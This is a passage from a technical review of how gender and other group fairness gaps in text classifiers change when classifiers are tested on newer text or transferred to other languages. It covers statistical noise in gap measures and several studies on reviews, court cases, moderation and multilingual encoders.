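This advantage disappears when one asks whether a classifier has become less fair over time or in a new language. The source and target test sets contain different texts, so the errors in the two estimated gaps are independent and their variances add. If each gap has a standard error of 0.03, the change between them has a standard error of 0.042.

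Small groups also make gaps look larger on average. A gap is an absolute value, so chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out. Even if the classifier treats both groups identically, the measured gap averages about 0.8 times the standard error. With 931 documents in one group and 69 in the other, and acceptance rates of one half, that comes to 0.05, as large as the pre-registered threshold. The inflation becomes negligible once the true gap is more than about twice the standard error.

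Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the same problem affects several common summaries of differences between groups. For the variance of the group rates, the measured value equals, on average, the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the groups' rates, so one can estimate the noise and subtract it. When they did this for a model trained on the Adult income data, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant no longer were.

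The GAP score for tasks with many labels has the same weakness because it averages squared gaps. If every occupation has a true gap of zero and a standard error of five points, the score will be about five.

The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test set with replacement and recalculates the measure each time, doesn't fix this by itself. The measured rates already contain chance variation and resampling adds more, so Lum and colleagues need a second correction to get reliable intervals. An interval for an absolute gap also almost never includes zero, because resamples rarely give exactly equal rates. In the legal study, the gender gap for Article 2 was 0.015 with an interval from 0.001 to 0.061, but a lower end above zero isn't evidence of a real difference.

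Group composition cancels out of the equality difference in theory, but it still affects the measured value through sampling error. For a test set of n texts in which one group's share is w and both groups have the same rate p, the standard error of the gap is √( p(1 − p) / (n × w × (1 − w)) ), which is smallest when the groups are equally large. With 1,000 documents and an acceptance rate of one half, a classifier that treats both groups identically would show an average absolute gap of 2.5 points if the documents were evenly divided and 5 points if they were divided 931 to 69. Someone comparing the two test sets could easily mistake the larger gap for a loss of fairness.

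Rare labels have a similar effect on error rates. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2024), Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues listed all 553,270,671 ways in which 56 examples can fall into the eight combinations of group, true label and prediction. They found that equal opportunity and predictive parity were more sensitive to an imbalance between labels than equality of accuracy was. This is consistent with the result that true positive rates don't depend on the base rate, because that result concerns a single classifier followed through a shift. Brzezinski and colleagues instead looked at the spread of each measure's values across all possible outcomes, counting each outcome as equally likely, which they admit is a strong assumption. If each group has only one positive example, its true positive rate is either 0% or 100%, so the gap between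 the groups is either 0 or 100 points. Accuracy uses all of a group's examples, so a single prediction changes it much less.

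## Training on older text and testing on newer text

We can't predict from theory whether a change of vocabulary will widen or narrow the gap between women and men, so we have to measure it. Time is the most common cause of such change, because almost every classifier in use is applied to text newer than its training data. Many studies show that accuracy falls as the texts get newer. Few studies compare groups, and those that do don't isolate the effect of time.

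### What changes with time, and why a random split hides it

New events bring new words, and old words change meaning. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, cite "quarantine", which the COVID-19 pandemic suddenly made common, and "sick", which can now be praise. The share of abusive comments can also rise or fall, and moderators can change their standards for what counts as abuse. The mix of authors may change too. If only the proportions of women and men change, the gap between the two groups stays the same, but new users may also write differently from the old ones.

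A random split hides all of this because the training and test texts come from the same period. For example, a classifier tested on a comment from May 2020 has also trained on other comments from that month. In real use, a classifier labels new texts after training only on older ones.

Justen and colleagues studied 256,173 reader comments that a German newspaper received between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators had rejected 6.6% of them. The researchers trained one classifier on comments from the first year and another on the same number of comments from the whole period, then tested both on the same comments from the last eight months. The classifier trained on the first year did clearly worse in the early months of the pandemic. Justen and colleagues also cite an earlier study of Italian tweets, in which the F1 scores of two hate-speech classifiers fell by 0.23 and 0.28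 within six months, on a scale from 0 to 1. *HALTT* (2026), which introduces a historical dictionary of hateful words, describes such sharp drops as a consistent finding.

The size of the loss depends on the task. Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, trained ten language models on tweets from before the test period and, for comparison, on the same number of tweets including some from the test period. Using only older tweets lowered scores by an average of 4.5 points for hate speech, 0.8 for topics and practically nothing for sentiment. The hate-speech test tweets came from the eleven days right after the training period, so even a short time difference can matter. Many of these tweets were about particular events or celebrities, whereas the words people use to express pleasure or annoyance change little from year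 to year.

Part of the hate-speech loss came from the older tweets containing a smaller share of hateful ones. When Ushio and Camacho-Collados gave both training sets the same share of hateful tweets, the loss shrank but didn't disappear.

*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) reports that random splits consistently overestimate performance on new data. In *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* (2026), the score for headlines about clinical studies was 4.2 times as high with a random split as with a chronological one, but headlines about mergers were an exception and scored lower with the random split.

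Time can also affect one kind of error more than another. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) describes a detector of AI-generated text, trained on data from 2010, that became gradually worse at recognising human writing from later years up to 2020, while its predictions for AI-generated text hardly changed. Similarly, if women's language on a website changes faster than men's, a classifier's errors on women's texts may rise while those on men's texts stay the same.

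### Four periods of Trustpilot reviews

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of time on Trustpilot reviews in four languages. They divided the English, French and German reviews by year from 2011 to 2014, and the Danish ones into four two-year periods from 2007–08 to 2013–14. Within each language they cut every period down to the size of the smallest, so that the amount of data couldn't affect the comparison. They used 70% of each period for training and 30% for testing, and fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on each period's training data. This gave 16 pairs of training and test periods per language, and they averaged three runs for each pair.

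They measured performance with macro-F1 and AUC. For a given label, F1 combines the share of the classifier's predictions that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the five possible star ratings, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one. AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a random text with a certain label than to a random text without it.

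The temporal effect for a pair of periods is

score(trained on period i, tested on period j) − score(trained on period j, tested on period j)

Both terms use the same test reviews, so the result doesn't depend on whether one year's reviews are harder to classify than another's. Performance generally fell more the further apart the training and test periods were. Training on the first period and testing on the last lowered performance by more than 3% in English, French and Danish, while the drop between neighbouring periods was usually smaller. The Danish periods are twice as long, so the Danish drop built up over about six years, compared with three for English and French.

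This is compatible with the finding that sentiment classification of tweets hardly suffers when the test tweets are newer. Ushio and Camacho-Collados measured accuracy on two labels, whereas macro-F1 on five ratings gives each rating a fifth of the score, however rare it is. In the French reviews, the most common rating is 28 times as frequent as the least common. With 24,434 reviews in total, a French test set has at most about 1,800 reviews. If the mix of ratings is the same in each period, fewer than 60 of those would have the rarest rating.

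Liu and colleagues averaged three runs with different training seeds, but they drew the reviews and split them into training and test sets with a single fixed seed. Averaging therefore reduces chance variation from training, but not from the choice of reviews within the same years. A loss that grows with distance in time in several languages is still fairly convincing, but differences of a point or so between languages are not.

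### Gender gaps by period

Liu and colleagues conclude that time can significantly affect gender fairness as well as performance. However, they report gender gaps only in the experiments that test their adaptation method, Mixture of Temporal Experts, and only for reviews from the last period. For the 16 pairs of periods, they report macro-F1 and AUC but no fairness scores. Their claim about time and gender is therefore based on a single test period, so readers can't tell whether the gap grew or shrank.

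The appendix comes closest to a comparison over time. It adds an experiment in which the training data come only from the first period and the test data from the last. These are the "Fair" scores of the classifier without any adaptation, where lower is better:

| | English | French | German | Danish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 2.21 | 2.00 | 2.15 | 2.13 |
| Trained on the first period only | 2.21 | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.16 |

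The scores differ by at most 0.04, but the two rows may describe nearly the same experiment. According to the appendix, the researchers also trained the unadapted classifier in the main experiment on a single period, chosen because it showed the largest loss. If that was the first period, the small difference doesn't show that older training data hardly affect gender fairness. The macro-F1 scores are consistent with this explanation, differing by less than 0.4 points in every language.

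The reviews all have gender labels, so the researchers could answer the question by calculating error rates for women and men in each of the 16 pairs. The gaps could well stay the same while performance falls. *Retiring Adult* (2021) found that, on US census data, fairness criteria were more stable over time than accuracy, but census data, unlike reviews, have no changing vocabulary.

### Group disparities in legal cases

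*FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) is a broader test, with four collections of court cases in five languages. In each collection, the models are trained on the oldest cases, tuned on later ones and tested on the newest.

| Cases | Language | What the classifier predicts | Groups defined by | Training cases | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | English | Which articles a state violated, if any | Applicant's gender, applicant's age, defendant state | 9,000 (2001–16) | 1,000 (2017–19) |
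| US Supreme Court | English | One of 14 issue areas | Type of respondent, direction of the decision | 7,400 (1946–82) | 931 (1991–2016) |
| Federal Supreme Court of Switzerland | German, French, Italian | Approval or dismissal | Language, legal area, region | 59,700 (2000–14) | 17,400 (2017–20) |
| Chinese criminal cases | Chinese | Severity of the crime, in six levels | Defendant's gender, region | 80,000 (2013–17) | 12,000 (2018) |

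Chalkidis and colleagues call a classifier fair if its macro-F1 is the same for every group. Unlike equalized odds, macro-F1 depends on base rates, so two groups with identical error rates can still have different scores.

With ordinary training, the best and worst groups scored as follows:

| Cases and attribute | Best group | Worst group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| European: defendant state | Central and Eastern Europe, 70.2 | Other states, 48.7 | 21.5 |
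| European: applicant's age | 36 to 65, 59.7 | 35 or younger, 46.2 | 13.5 |
| European: applicant's gender | Women, 60.6 | Men, 54.4 | 6.2 |
| US: type of respondent | Organisations, 81.1 | Persons, 74.9 | 6.2 |
| US: direction of the decision | Conservative, 80.8 | Liberal, 76.2 | 4.6 |
| Swiss: legal area | Penal law, 83.4 | Public law, 56.9 | 26.5 |
| Swiss: region | Eastern Switzerland, 73.6 | Federation, 63.9 | 9.7 |
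| Swiss: language | French, 70.6 | Italian, 65.2 | 5.4 |
| Chinese: region | Beijing, 66.8 | Sichuan, 56.4 | 10.4 |
| Chinese: defendant's gender | Men, 60.3 | Women, 60.1 | 0.2 |

The differences between women and men are among the smaller ones. Women made up about a quarter of the European training cases with a known gender, yet the classifier did better on their cases than on men's. In the Chinese data they made up only 8%, and the classifier did about equally well on women's and men's cases. The classifier did worst on the group with the fewest training cases for only four of the ten attributes.

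The gender difference in the European cases is also uncertain. If the test set has the same proportions as the training set, only about 170 of its 1,000 cases have a female applicant. Macro-F1 averages the scores for many articles, and each of those scores would depend on even fewer of these cases.

The difference between women's and men's scores also depends on which states the cases are against. Women's cases scored 5.5 points higher than men's in cases against Central and Eastern European states, and 12 points higher in cases against other states. Central and Eastern European states currently account for over 80% of both women's and men's cases. If that share fell, the overall difference between women and men could grow, even if the classifier did as well as before on each kind of case.

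Chalkidis and colleagues checked whether changes over time explained the disparities. For each group, they compared the label proportions in the training and test cases using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the proportions are identical. In the European data, the proportions changed more for women (0.26) than for men (0.17), but the score was higher for women. In the other data, larger changes didn't generally go with worse performance either. The divergence doesn't measure changes in the wording of the cases. FairLex also has no version with a random split, so its results don't show how large the disparities would be if the training and test cases came from the same period.

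### Training methods that try to protect the weaker groups

Chalkidis and colleagues tested four methods designed to help groups that ordinary training neglects because they contribute little to the average loss. All four methods use the same number of cases from each group in every training step.

- Adversarial removal adds a second classifier that tries to predict the group from the encoder's output. Training rewards the encoder for making this prediction fail.
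- Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) gives more weight to groups with a high loss. It multiplies each group's weight by e raised to the power of its loss and then rescales the weights. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.4 and 0.9, the second group's weight rises from 50% to 62%.
- Risk extrapolation (V-REx) adds the variance of the group losses to the average loss, which penalises a classifier for doing better on some groups than on others.
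- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for an encoding from which one and the same classifier works best for every group.

Chalkidis and colleagues also tried equal sampling on its own. Their published scores make it possible to count how often each method did better than ordinary training across the ten attributes:

| Method | Smaller disparity between groups | Higher score for the worst group |
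|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling only | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Adversarial removal | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Group DRO | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| IRM | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| V-REx | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

V-REx reduced the disparity most often, but usually without helping the worst group. In an extreme example, adversarial removal halved the disparity between liberal and conservative US Supreme Court decisions, but the average score fell from 78.1 to 41.0.

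Group DRO had the best result for gender in the European cases. It cut the disparity by more than a third, but mostly by lowering the score for women, since the score for men rose by only 0.6 points. In the Chinese cases, where ordinary training already gave men and women nearly equal scores, every method lowered the score of the worse-off gender. In the Swiss cases, Group DRO raised the score of the worst-scoring language by 4.9 points but lowered the score of the worst-scoring region by 3.7.

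Chalkidis and colleagues attribute these failures to groups and labels that are imbalanced and whose proportions change over time. Earlier, more controlled experiments had avoided these conditions. Group DRO protects against a change in how common each group is, because it improves the result for the group with the highest loss, but it can't protect against changes within a group. For example, if younger applicants bring different kinds of complaints in 2017–19 than in 2001–16, a classifier tuned to treat age groups equally on the older cases may not do so on the newer ones. V-REx relies on the assumption that differences between the training groups resemble the differences in later data, and there's no reason to expect a change over fifteen years to resemble the difference between women and men.

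This explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody repeated the experiment with stable proportions. The same study also found no general link between changing labels and group disparities, which seems to weaken the explanation a little. Both can be true if changes over time don't cause the disparities but still interfere with attempts to correct them. The choice of measure may also have contributed, because the methods act on the loss, in which a rare label hardly counts, while macro-F1 gives that label the same weight as any other.

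### Newer training text written by language models

Newer text from the web increasingly includes text written by language models, which could limit how much retraining on it helps. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested how training on such text affects gender gaps in occupation prediction. They changed only the training text and used the same human-written test biographies throughout.

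The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 biographies from Bias in Bios, with equal numbers from each of the 28 occupations. The model then wrote new biographies to replace the human ones as training data, and the researchers repeated this for five generations in two ways. In the "recursive" version, each generation continued training the previous model. In the "iterative" version, each generation started again from the same initial model and used the previous model only to generate the training text.

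The model also generated the biographies in two ways. In "seeded" generation, it continued a real biography from its first 30 tokens (words or parts of words). In "few-shot" generation, it wrote a whole biography when given three real ones from the same occupation as examples.

To measure bias, Proskurina and colleagues had each model choose between a person's real occupation and one fixed alternative. The gap is the share of men the model classified correctly minus the share of women. A positive number means that it did better for men. After five generations the gaps, in percentage points, were:

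| Occupation | After human text | Recursive, seeded | Recursive, few-shot | Iterative, seeded | Iterative, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | 20.5 | 49.0 | 0.2 | 12.4 | 49.7 |
| Professor | 21.7 | 31.2 | 4.2 | 49.2 | 33.9 |
| Nurse | −8.8 | −42.8 | −28.7 | −11.7 | −10.4 |
| Interior designer | −30.1 | −20.7 | −7.4 | −35.9 | −31.8 |
| Rapper | 15.3 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 15.2 | 19.3 |
| Surgeon | 4.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
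| Software engineer | −5.0 | 5.6 | −1.7 | −1.0 | 3.4 |
| All 28 (root mean square) | 13.2 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

The alternative to "attorney" was always "paralegal", and about 85% of the paralegals in the test data are women. A gap of 49.7 points therefore means that the model mistook female attorneys for paralegals far more often than male attorneys. The original model had no such gap. The gap was 20.5 points after training on human biographies and then more than doubled in two of the four settings.

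In the other two settings the attorney gap shrank, and other occupations also went against the trend. The surgeon gap narrowed in all four settings, and the software engineer gap changed sign in two. In the iterative few-shot setting, where the attorney gap grew most, 19 gaps widened, seven narrowed and two stayed the same. The overall gap ended larger than it started in every setting, but barely so with recursive few-shot training, where it had peaked at 18.8 in the second generation.

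The gap could shrink even as the model became less accurate overall. In the recursive few-shot setting, its accuracy at choosing the right occupation fell from 80.1% to 71.7%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, fell from 42.1% to 24.6%, about what random guessing would give.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. Results from the first generation support this, since the overall gap rose by 2.7 to 4.3 points while the MMLU score fell by less than two. But the gaps for individual occupations vary too much between generations for firm conclusions. In the iterative few-shot setting, the gap for physicians went from 7.3 points to 29.2, 7.9, 51.7 and 16.6 over five generations. The test biographies never changed, so these jumps must come from the generated text and the training. A much larger model, or a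 mixture of human and generated text, might behave differently.

### Group gaps in content moderation

Research on moderation systems has mostly examined either change over time or differences between groups. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) come close to combining the two in *DriftGuard*. They trained a classifier on older texts from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, and tested it on comments from 2017. The text as a whole had changed little. The distance between the older and newer texts, based on short sequences of characters, was 0.08, well below the 0.30 at which their system raises an alarm. But the share of comments attacking someone's identity had risen by 3.3 percentage points, and the share of all comments that were toxic but missed by the classifier had risen by 1.2 points.

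Website operators who monitored only the general wording would not have noticed either change. But Xin and colleagues don't report error rates for each targeted group, so the extra misses could be spread evenly or fall mainly on one group. The identity-attack results also concern the people a comment is about, so they don't show whether the classifier treats female and male authors alike.

*Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and compared how they treated different groups. The services relied heavily on identity terms such as "Jews" or "Gays". As a result, they missed hate speech that used coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people and people with disabilities, and flagged harmless posts that contained the terms. The audit covers a single point in time, and new coded expressions could change which groups the services fail to protect.

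With a commercial service, the classifier itself can also change without notice. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and ran the audit three times over 13 months. Only one of the four models from the first round was still available under the same name a year later, and its pattern of bias was significantly different. For example, its preference for founders from elite universities had fallen by about a fifth.

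These were investment decisions, but the same problem applies to any moderation service that a provider can update. If such a service treats women and men less equally than it did a year ago, the cause may be a change in the texts or in the classifier. Rerunning last year's test texts would show whether the classifier has changed. Measuring the effect of newer texts also requires a newly labelled sample with enough texts from each group.

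## Training in one language and testing in another

Newly labelled texts are even harder to get in another language. English has far more labelled text than most languages, so developers often train a classifier on English examples and use it on, say, Spanish texts. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. It is "zero-shot" if the classifier gets no labelled examples in the target language, and "few-shot" if it gets a small number. Differences in how well the classifier works for women and men may carry over to the new language.

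### One encoder for several languages

Transfer requires an encoder that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, whatever their language.

An older way to do this uses word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from the words that usually surround each word. Researchers compute the vectors for each language separately, then learn a mapping that moves the words of one language close to their translations in the other. Multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa need no such mapping because each is trained on text in many languages at once.

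Suppose an English classifier has learned to tell nurses from surgeons partly by feminine cues, because most nurses in its training data were women. It adds 0.5 times the strength of these cues to its score for "nurse". In women's English biographies without names and pronouns, the average strength is 0.2, so the cues add 0.1. In Spanish biographies the average might be 1.0, so they would add 0.5, and the classifier would mistake more female surgeons for nurses. This only happens if the encoder represents Spanish and English feminine cues similarly. If it doesn't, the classifier's weight on feminine cues has little effect in Spanish, and the gap between women and men may shrink.

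Spanish cues are often stronger because nouns and adjectives have masculine and feminine forms. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) gives the example of a test sentence that begins "Ella es" (she is), where grammar alone points to *ingeniera*, the feminine word for engineer. But Spanish can also leave gender unmarked where English marks it. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) dropped 37 of 2,534 machine-translated test items whose two alternatives had become identical, mostly because the target language didn't mark gender on the pronoun. Thirteen of the 37 were in Spanish.

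Encoders also don't learn all languages equally well. Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury (2023) explain in *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* that languages with little text benefit from sharing a model with languages that have more, but that performance starts to fall if the model covers too many languages. A poor encoding of Portuguese may cause more errors for everyone, but the increase may differ between women and men.

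Finally, the correct label may depend on culture. The Japanese word *gaijin* means roughly "foreigner" but is more negative, so a classifier that treats the two words alike may misjudge the sentiment.

### Occupation prediction with aligned word vectors

*Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) extended Bias in Bios with 82,863 Spanish, 59,490 French and 12,976 German biographies from the same web archives. The English data have about 1.2 men for every woman, compared with 2.5 in French, 2.7 in Spanish and 3.5 in German. The researchers removed names, pronouns and titles such as "Ms.", but not the feminine endings of other words.

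They first measured bias in the word vectors themselves, using 257 pairs of masculine and feminine occupation words, such as *doctor* and *doctora*:

bias = average of |distance(masculine form, male words) − distance(feminine form, female words)|

The male and female words are terms such as "he" and "she". The distance between two vectors is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. A score of zero means that *doctora* is as close to the female words as *doctor* is to the male ones, and the same holds for every other pair.

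English vectors scored 0.083. Mapping them into the Spanish, German or French space lowered their score to between 0.063 and 0.070. Mapping Spanish vectors into the English space raised their score from 0.080 to 0.089, while mapping them into the German space lowered it to 0.063. German and French vectors also scored higher in the English space, but those increases were not statistically significant. A pure rotation would have left every angle between two Spanish words unchanged, so the mapping must also have distorted the space.

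Zhao and colleagues recommend mapping into a language with grammatical gender, but their test with Turkish casts some doubt on grammatical gender as the explanation for the lower bias. Turkish has neither grammatical gender nor gendered pronouns, yet mapping English into its space lowered the bias score to 0.059, further than mapping into any of the other three languages. The Turkish mapping was also poor, finding the right translation only 53% of the time, compared with about 80% for the others. Some of the apparent reduction in bias may therefore be a loss of information.

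The researchers then trained occupation classifiers on these vectors. They measured the gap as the difference between women's and men's true positive rates (the share classified correctly within an occupation), averaged over occupations. When they trained and tested in the same language, mapping into the English space increased the gap from 6.6 to 7.1 points in Spanish, from 10.4 to 15.4 in German and from 11.6 to 13.0 in French. Mapping into a language with grammatical gender reduced the gap in seven of nine cases.

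For transfer, they trained a classifier in one language and then trained it further on a fifth of the biographies in the other. For German, which had the fewest biographies, they used the whole dataset. They did this once with the vectors in the English space and once with the vectors in the other language's space. They also repeated the experiment after balancing the training data by gender within each occupation, which is conditional balance. To do this they upsampled, meaning that they repeated biographies of the rarer gender. These are the gaps in percentage points (a few rows in the paper have misprinted labels, and the table assumes that they follow the same order as the rest):

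| Transfer | Original data, English space | Original data, other space | Balanced data, English space | Balanced data, other space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 2.8 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Spanish to English | 10.1 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| English to German | 16.5 | 13.6 | 10.7 | 9.1 |
| German to English | 7.1 | 6.5 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| English to French | 6.0 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| French to English | 8.3 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

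With the original data, the English space gave the larger gap in only three of the six transfers. With balanced data, it gave the larger gap in all six, although the difference exceeded two points only for English-to-Spanish. The evidence that the direction of alignment matters for transfer therefore comes mainly from the balanced experiment.

Balancing did not reduce the gap overall. The gap rose in eight of the twelve comparisons, and its average went from 8.4 to 8.6 points. The test data seem to have kept their original mix of women and men. The published accuracies imply that women made up about 30% of the Spanish test biographies both with and without balancing, so a different test mix doesn't explain the result. But the paper doesn't specify whether the upsampling included the biographies in the target language, and it doesn't report how much the results varied between training runs.

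The German results are especially noisy. The accuracies published for the original data fit a German test set of exactly 152 women and 386 men. That would be an average of about 15 women in each of the ten occupations. Chance alone could then produce an average gap of around 12 points, so one can't conclude much from the fall from 16.5 to 10.7.

Zhao and colleagues also tried mapping both languages into a space of English vectors from which they had removed much of the gender information. Compared with the ordinary English space, this reduced the gap by 0.5 to 2.5 points and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 6 points across all six balanced transfers.

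After transfer, a classifier can have a small gap between women and men because it does poorly on both. If it never recognises an occupation, for example, it has no gap for that occupation. The classifier with the smallest gap in the table, 2.8 points, predicted the right occupation for only 42% of the Spanish biographies, compared with 64% for one trained on Spanish.

Multilingual BERT allows a better comparison because it lost little accuracy in transfer:

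| Test language | Gap, trained in that language | Gap, transferred from English | Accuracy, trained in that language | Accuracy, transferred from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4.2 | 5.5 | 67.9% | 66.6% |
| German | 4.9 | 7.5 | 72.7% | 76.2% |
| French | 8.8 | 9.0 | 79.2% | 76.5% |

The gap was larger after transfer in all three languages, even in German, where accuracy improved. But the transfer experiments used only occupations common to all the languages, so the choice of occupations may explain part of the difference.

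### Sentiment scores for paired sentences

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, tested classifiers that predict ratings of one to five stars in English, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in the person mentioned, such as "The conversation with him/her was irritating". They measured bias as the average score for the male versions minus the average for the female versions. The bias would be 0.12, for example, if the classifier gave 12 of every 100 sentences one star less when they mentioned a woman instead of a man, and scored the rest the same.

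The researchers compared three kinds of classifier:

- The monolingual classifier uses a version of BERT for the target language and 200,000 product reviews in that language.
- An intermediate classifier uses multilingual BERT but the same reviews in the target language.
- The zero-shot classifier uses multilingual BERT and about 2.2 million English reviews.

The multilingual encoder causes any change in bias between the first and second classifiers, and the English training reviews cause any change between the second and third. There are also about ten times as many English reviews, so the second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. For English, the zero-shot classifier is trained and tested in the same language, so the only changes are the multilingual encoder and the larger number of reviews. The researchers trained each classifier five times and took a majority vote to reduce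 random variation.

The multilingual encoder showed more gender bias than single-language encoders in English, Japanese and Chinese, and less in Spanish and German. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had predicted this pattern. Spanish and German express gender through agreement between words, so a model trained on many languages gets a weaker gender signal than one trained only on Spanish or German. For English, Japanese and Chinese, multilingual training strengthens the signal. With only five languages the pattern could be a coincidence, but all five fit the prediction.

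They also tested for racial or anti-immigrant bias in four of the languages. It increased in German and Spanish and stayed about the same in English and Japanese. Including the gender results, bias increased in five of nine comparisons, decreased in two and changed little in two. The claim in the paper's abstract that transfer "usually" increases bias is only narrowly true of these counts, and for gender it depends on the language.

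The average also doesn't show what kinds of errors the classifiers make. In Japanese, the monolingual classifier had almost no gender bias on average, while both multilingual ones favoured women. In Chinese, the monolingual and zero-shot classifiers had average biases of similar size but opposite sign. When the gender changed, the monolingual classifier usually changed its rating by one star, while the zero-shot one often switched between very negative and very positive ratings.

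These sentence pairs don't measure gaps in error rates. A classifier that gives "irritating" four stars for both him and her gets a bias score of zero, although both ratings are wrong. The pairs also vary the gender of the person mentioned, not of the author. If female and male reviewers mention women equally often, a penalty for the word "her" creates no gap between the two groups of reviewers.

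### Gaps within a language and gaps across languages

When one classifier serves several languages, someone has to decide whether to measure fairness in each language or in all of them together. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model and Evaluation*, do both, using the multilingual hate-speech tweets:

- The monolingual equality difference is the equality difference for false positives within one language.
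- The multilingual equality difference is the same measure, computed after pooling the test tweets from all languages.
- The performance difference measures how far each language's macro-F1 lies from the average over languages.

A fourth measure, strategy destructiveness, is meant to show whether reducing bias for one attribute, such as gender, increases it for another, such as age. The printed formula takes the smaller of zero and the change in bias, so it would count only reductions. The researchers presumably meant the larger of the two.

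The pooled measure can be zero when there are large gaps in every language. In this invented example, each figure is the share of harmless tweets wrongly flagged:

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100/1,000 = 10% | 200/1,000 = 20% | 10 points |
| Spanish | 200/1,000 = 20% | 100/1,000 = 10% | 10 points |
| Pooled | 300/2,000 = 15% | 300/2,000 = 15% | 0 points |

The classifier treats men worse in English and women worse in Spanish, and pooling the two languages cancels the gaps. Averaging the absolute gaps would give 10 points.

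Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither language. This happens if the classifier makes more errors in one language and women and men use the languages in different proportions:

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10/200 = 5% | 40/800 = 5% | 0 points |
| Spanish | 200/800 = 25% | 50/200 = 25% | 0 points |
| Pooled | 210/1,000 = 21% | 90/1,000 = 9% | 12 points |

This pooled gap still matters, because a woman on this website is more likely than a man to have a harmless tweet flagged. But fixing it would require improving the classifier's performance on Spanish tweets, and adjusting how it treats women and men within Spanish would not help.

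The measures differ widely in Lin and colleagues' own results. When multilingual BERT was trained on all five languages together, the pooled gap between younger and older authors was 3.1 points, but the gap within languages was 0.1 points in Polish, 5.8 in English and 17.9 in Portuguese. English makes up most of the data, yet the pooled gap is smaller than the English one, so the other languages must have offset part of the English gap, through opposite gaps or through their mix of authors.

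Training one classifier on all the languages, instead of one per language, reduced the average age gap from 9.2 to 6.5 points. The gap fell in four languages and rose in Italian, from 2.3 to 5.5. Each classifier was trained from a single random seed, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

Performance also differed widely between languages, with macro-F1 ranging from 85.1 in English to 54.8 in Portuguese. So a user's language can matter as much as their gender or age, as it did in the Swiss court cases that Chalkidis and colleagues studied.

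Checking performance also helps to detect classifiers that seem fair only because they classify poorly. One debiasing method reduced the average age gap within languages to 3.6 points, but its average AUC was 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Lin and colleagues call this "false fairness". The classifier assigned most texts to the easier category, which left little room for its results to differ between groups.

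### Large language models as encoders

Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, compared multilingual BERT with seven versions of the Llama and Mistral language models on Zhao and colleagues' biographies. They didn't ask the models to name an occupation. They took the numbers from each model's last layer and trained a classifier on them, so the language model served as an encoder. The gaps in true positive rates between women and men were:

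| Encoder | English | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 15.4 | 27.6 | 22.8 |
| Seven language models, average | 13.4 | 27.0 | 22.6 |
| Seven language models, range | 12.5–14.0 | 23.3–31.0 | 16.3–26.1 |

The larger models had slightly smaller gaps in English and about the same gaps in German and French. Accuracy was also similar, at about 80% in English for all eight encoders. So occupation classifiers that use these language models also have gender gaps, at least when they are trained and tested in the same language. The models are small and date from 2024, so newer and much larger ones could differ.

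The German gap was the largest for every encoder, but in Zhao and colleagues' experiments with multilingual BERT it was smaller than the English gap. The two teams trained their classifiers differently and may have combined the occupations differently, so it would be unwise to conclude from either study that classifiers are less fair in German.

Shao and colleagues transferred a debiasing step between languages. They found the direction in the encoder's representations that varied most with gender in English biographies, removed it, and measured the gap in another language. If English and German share this direction, removing it should shrink the German gap. The results therefore give some evidence about whether gender is represented similarly across languages. Because the researchers transferred only the debiasing step, the results don't show whether transferring a classifier increases the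 gap in large models as it did in multilingual BERT.

Removing the English gender direction reduced the German gap from 27.6 to 23.1 points with multilingual BERT, but changed it by less than a point with each of the seven language models, sometimes upwards. Removing the French direction reduced the French gap in six of the seven, by more than four points in four of them, while removing the English direction reduced it in only three. The gender information behind these gaps seems to be largely specific to each language in the larger models. This could limit how far a gap learned in English carries over to other languages, but it also means that removing gender information in English doesn't fix the gaps in other languages.

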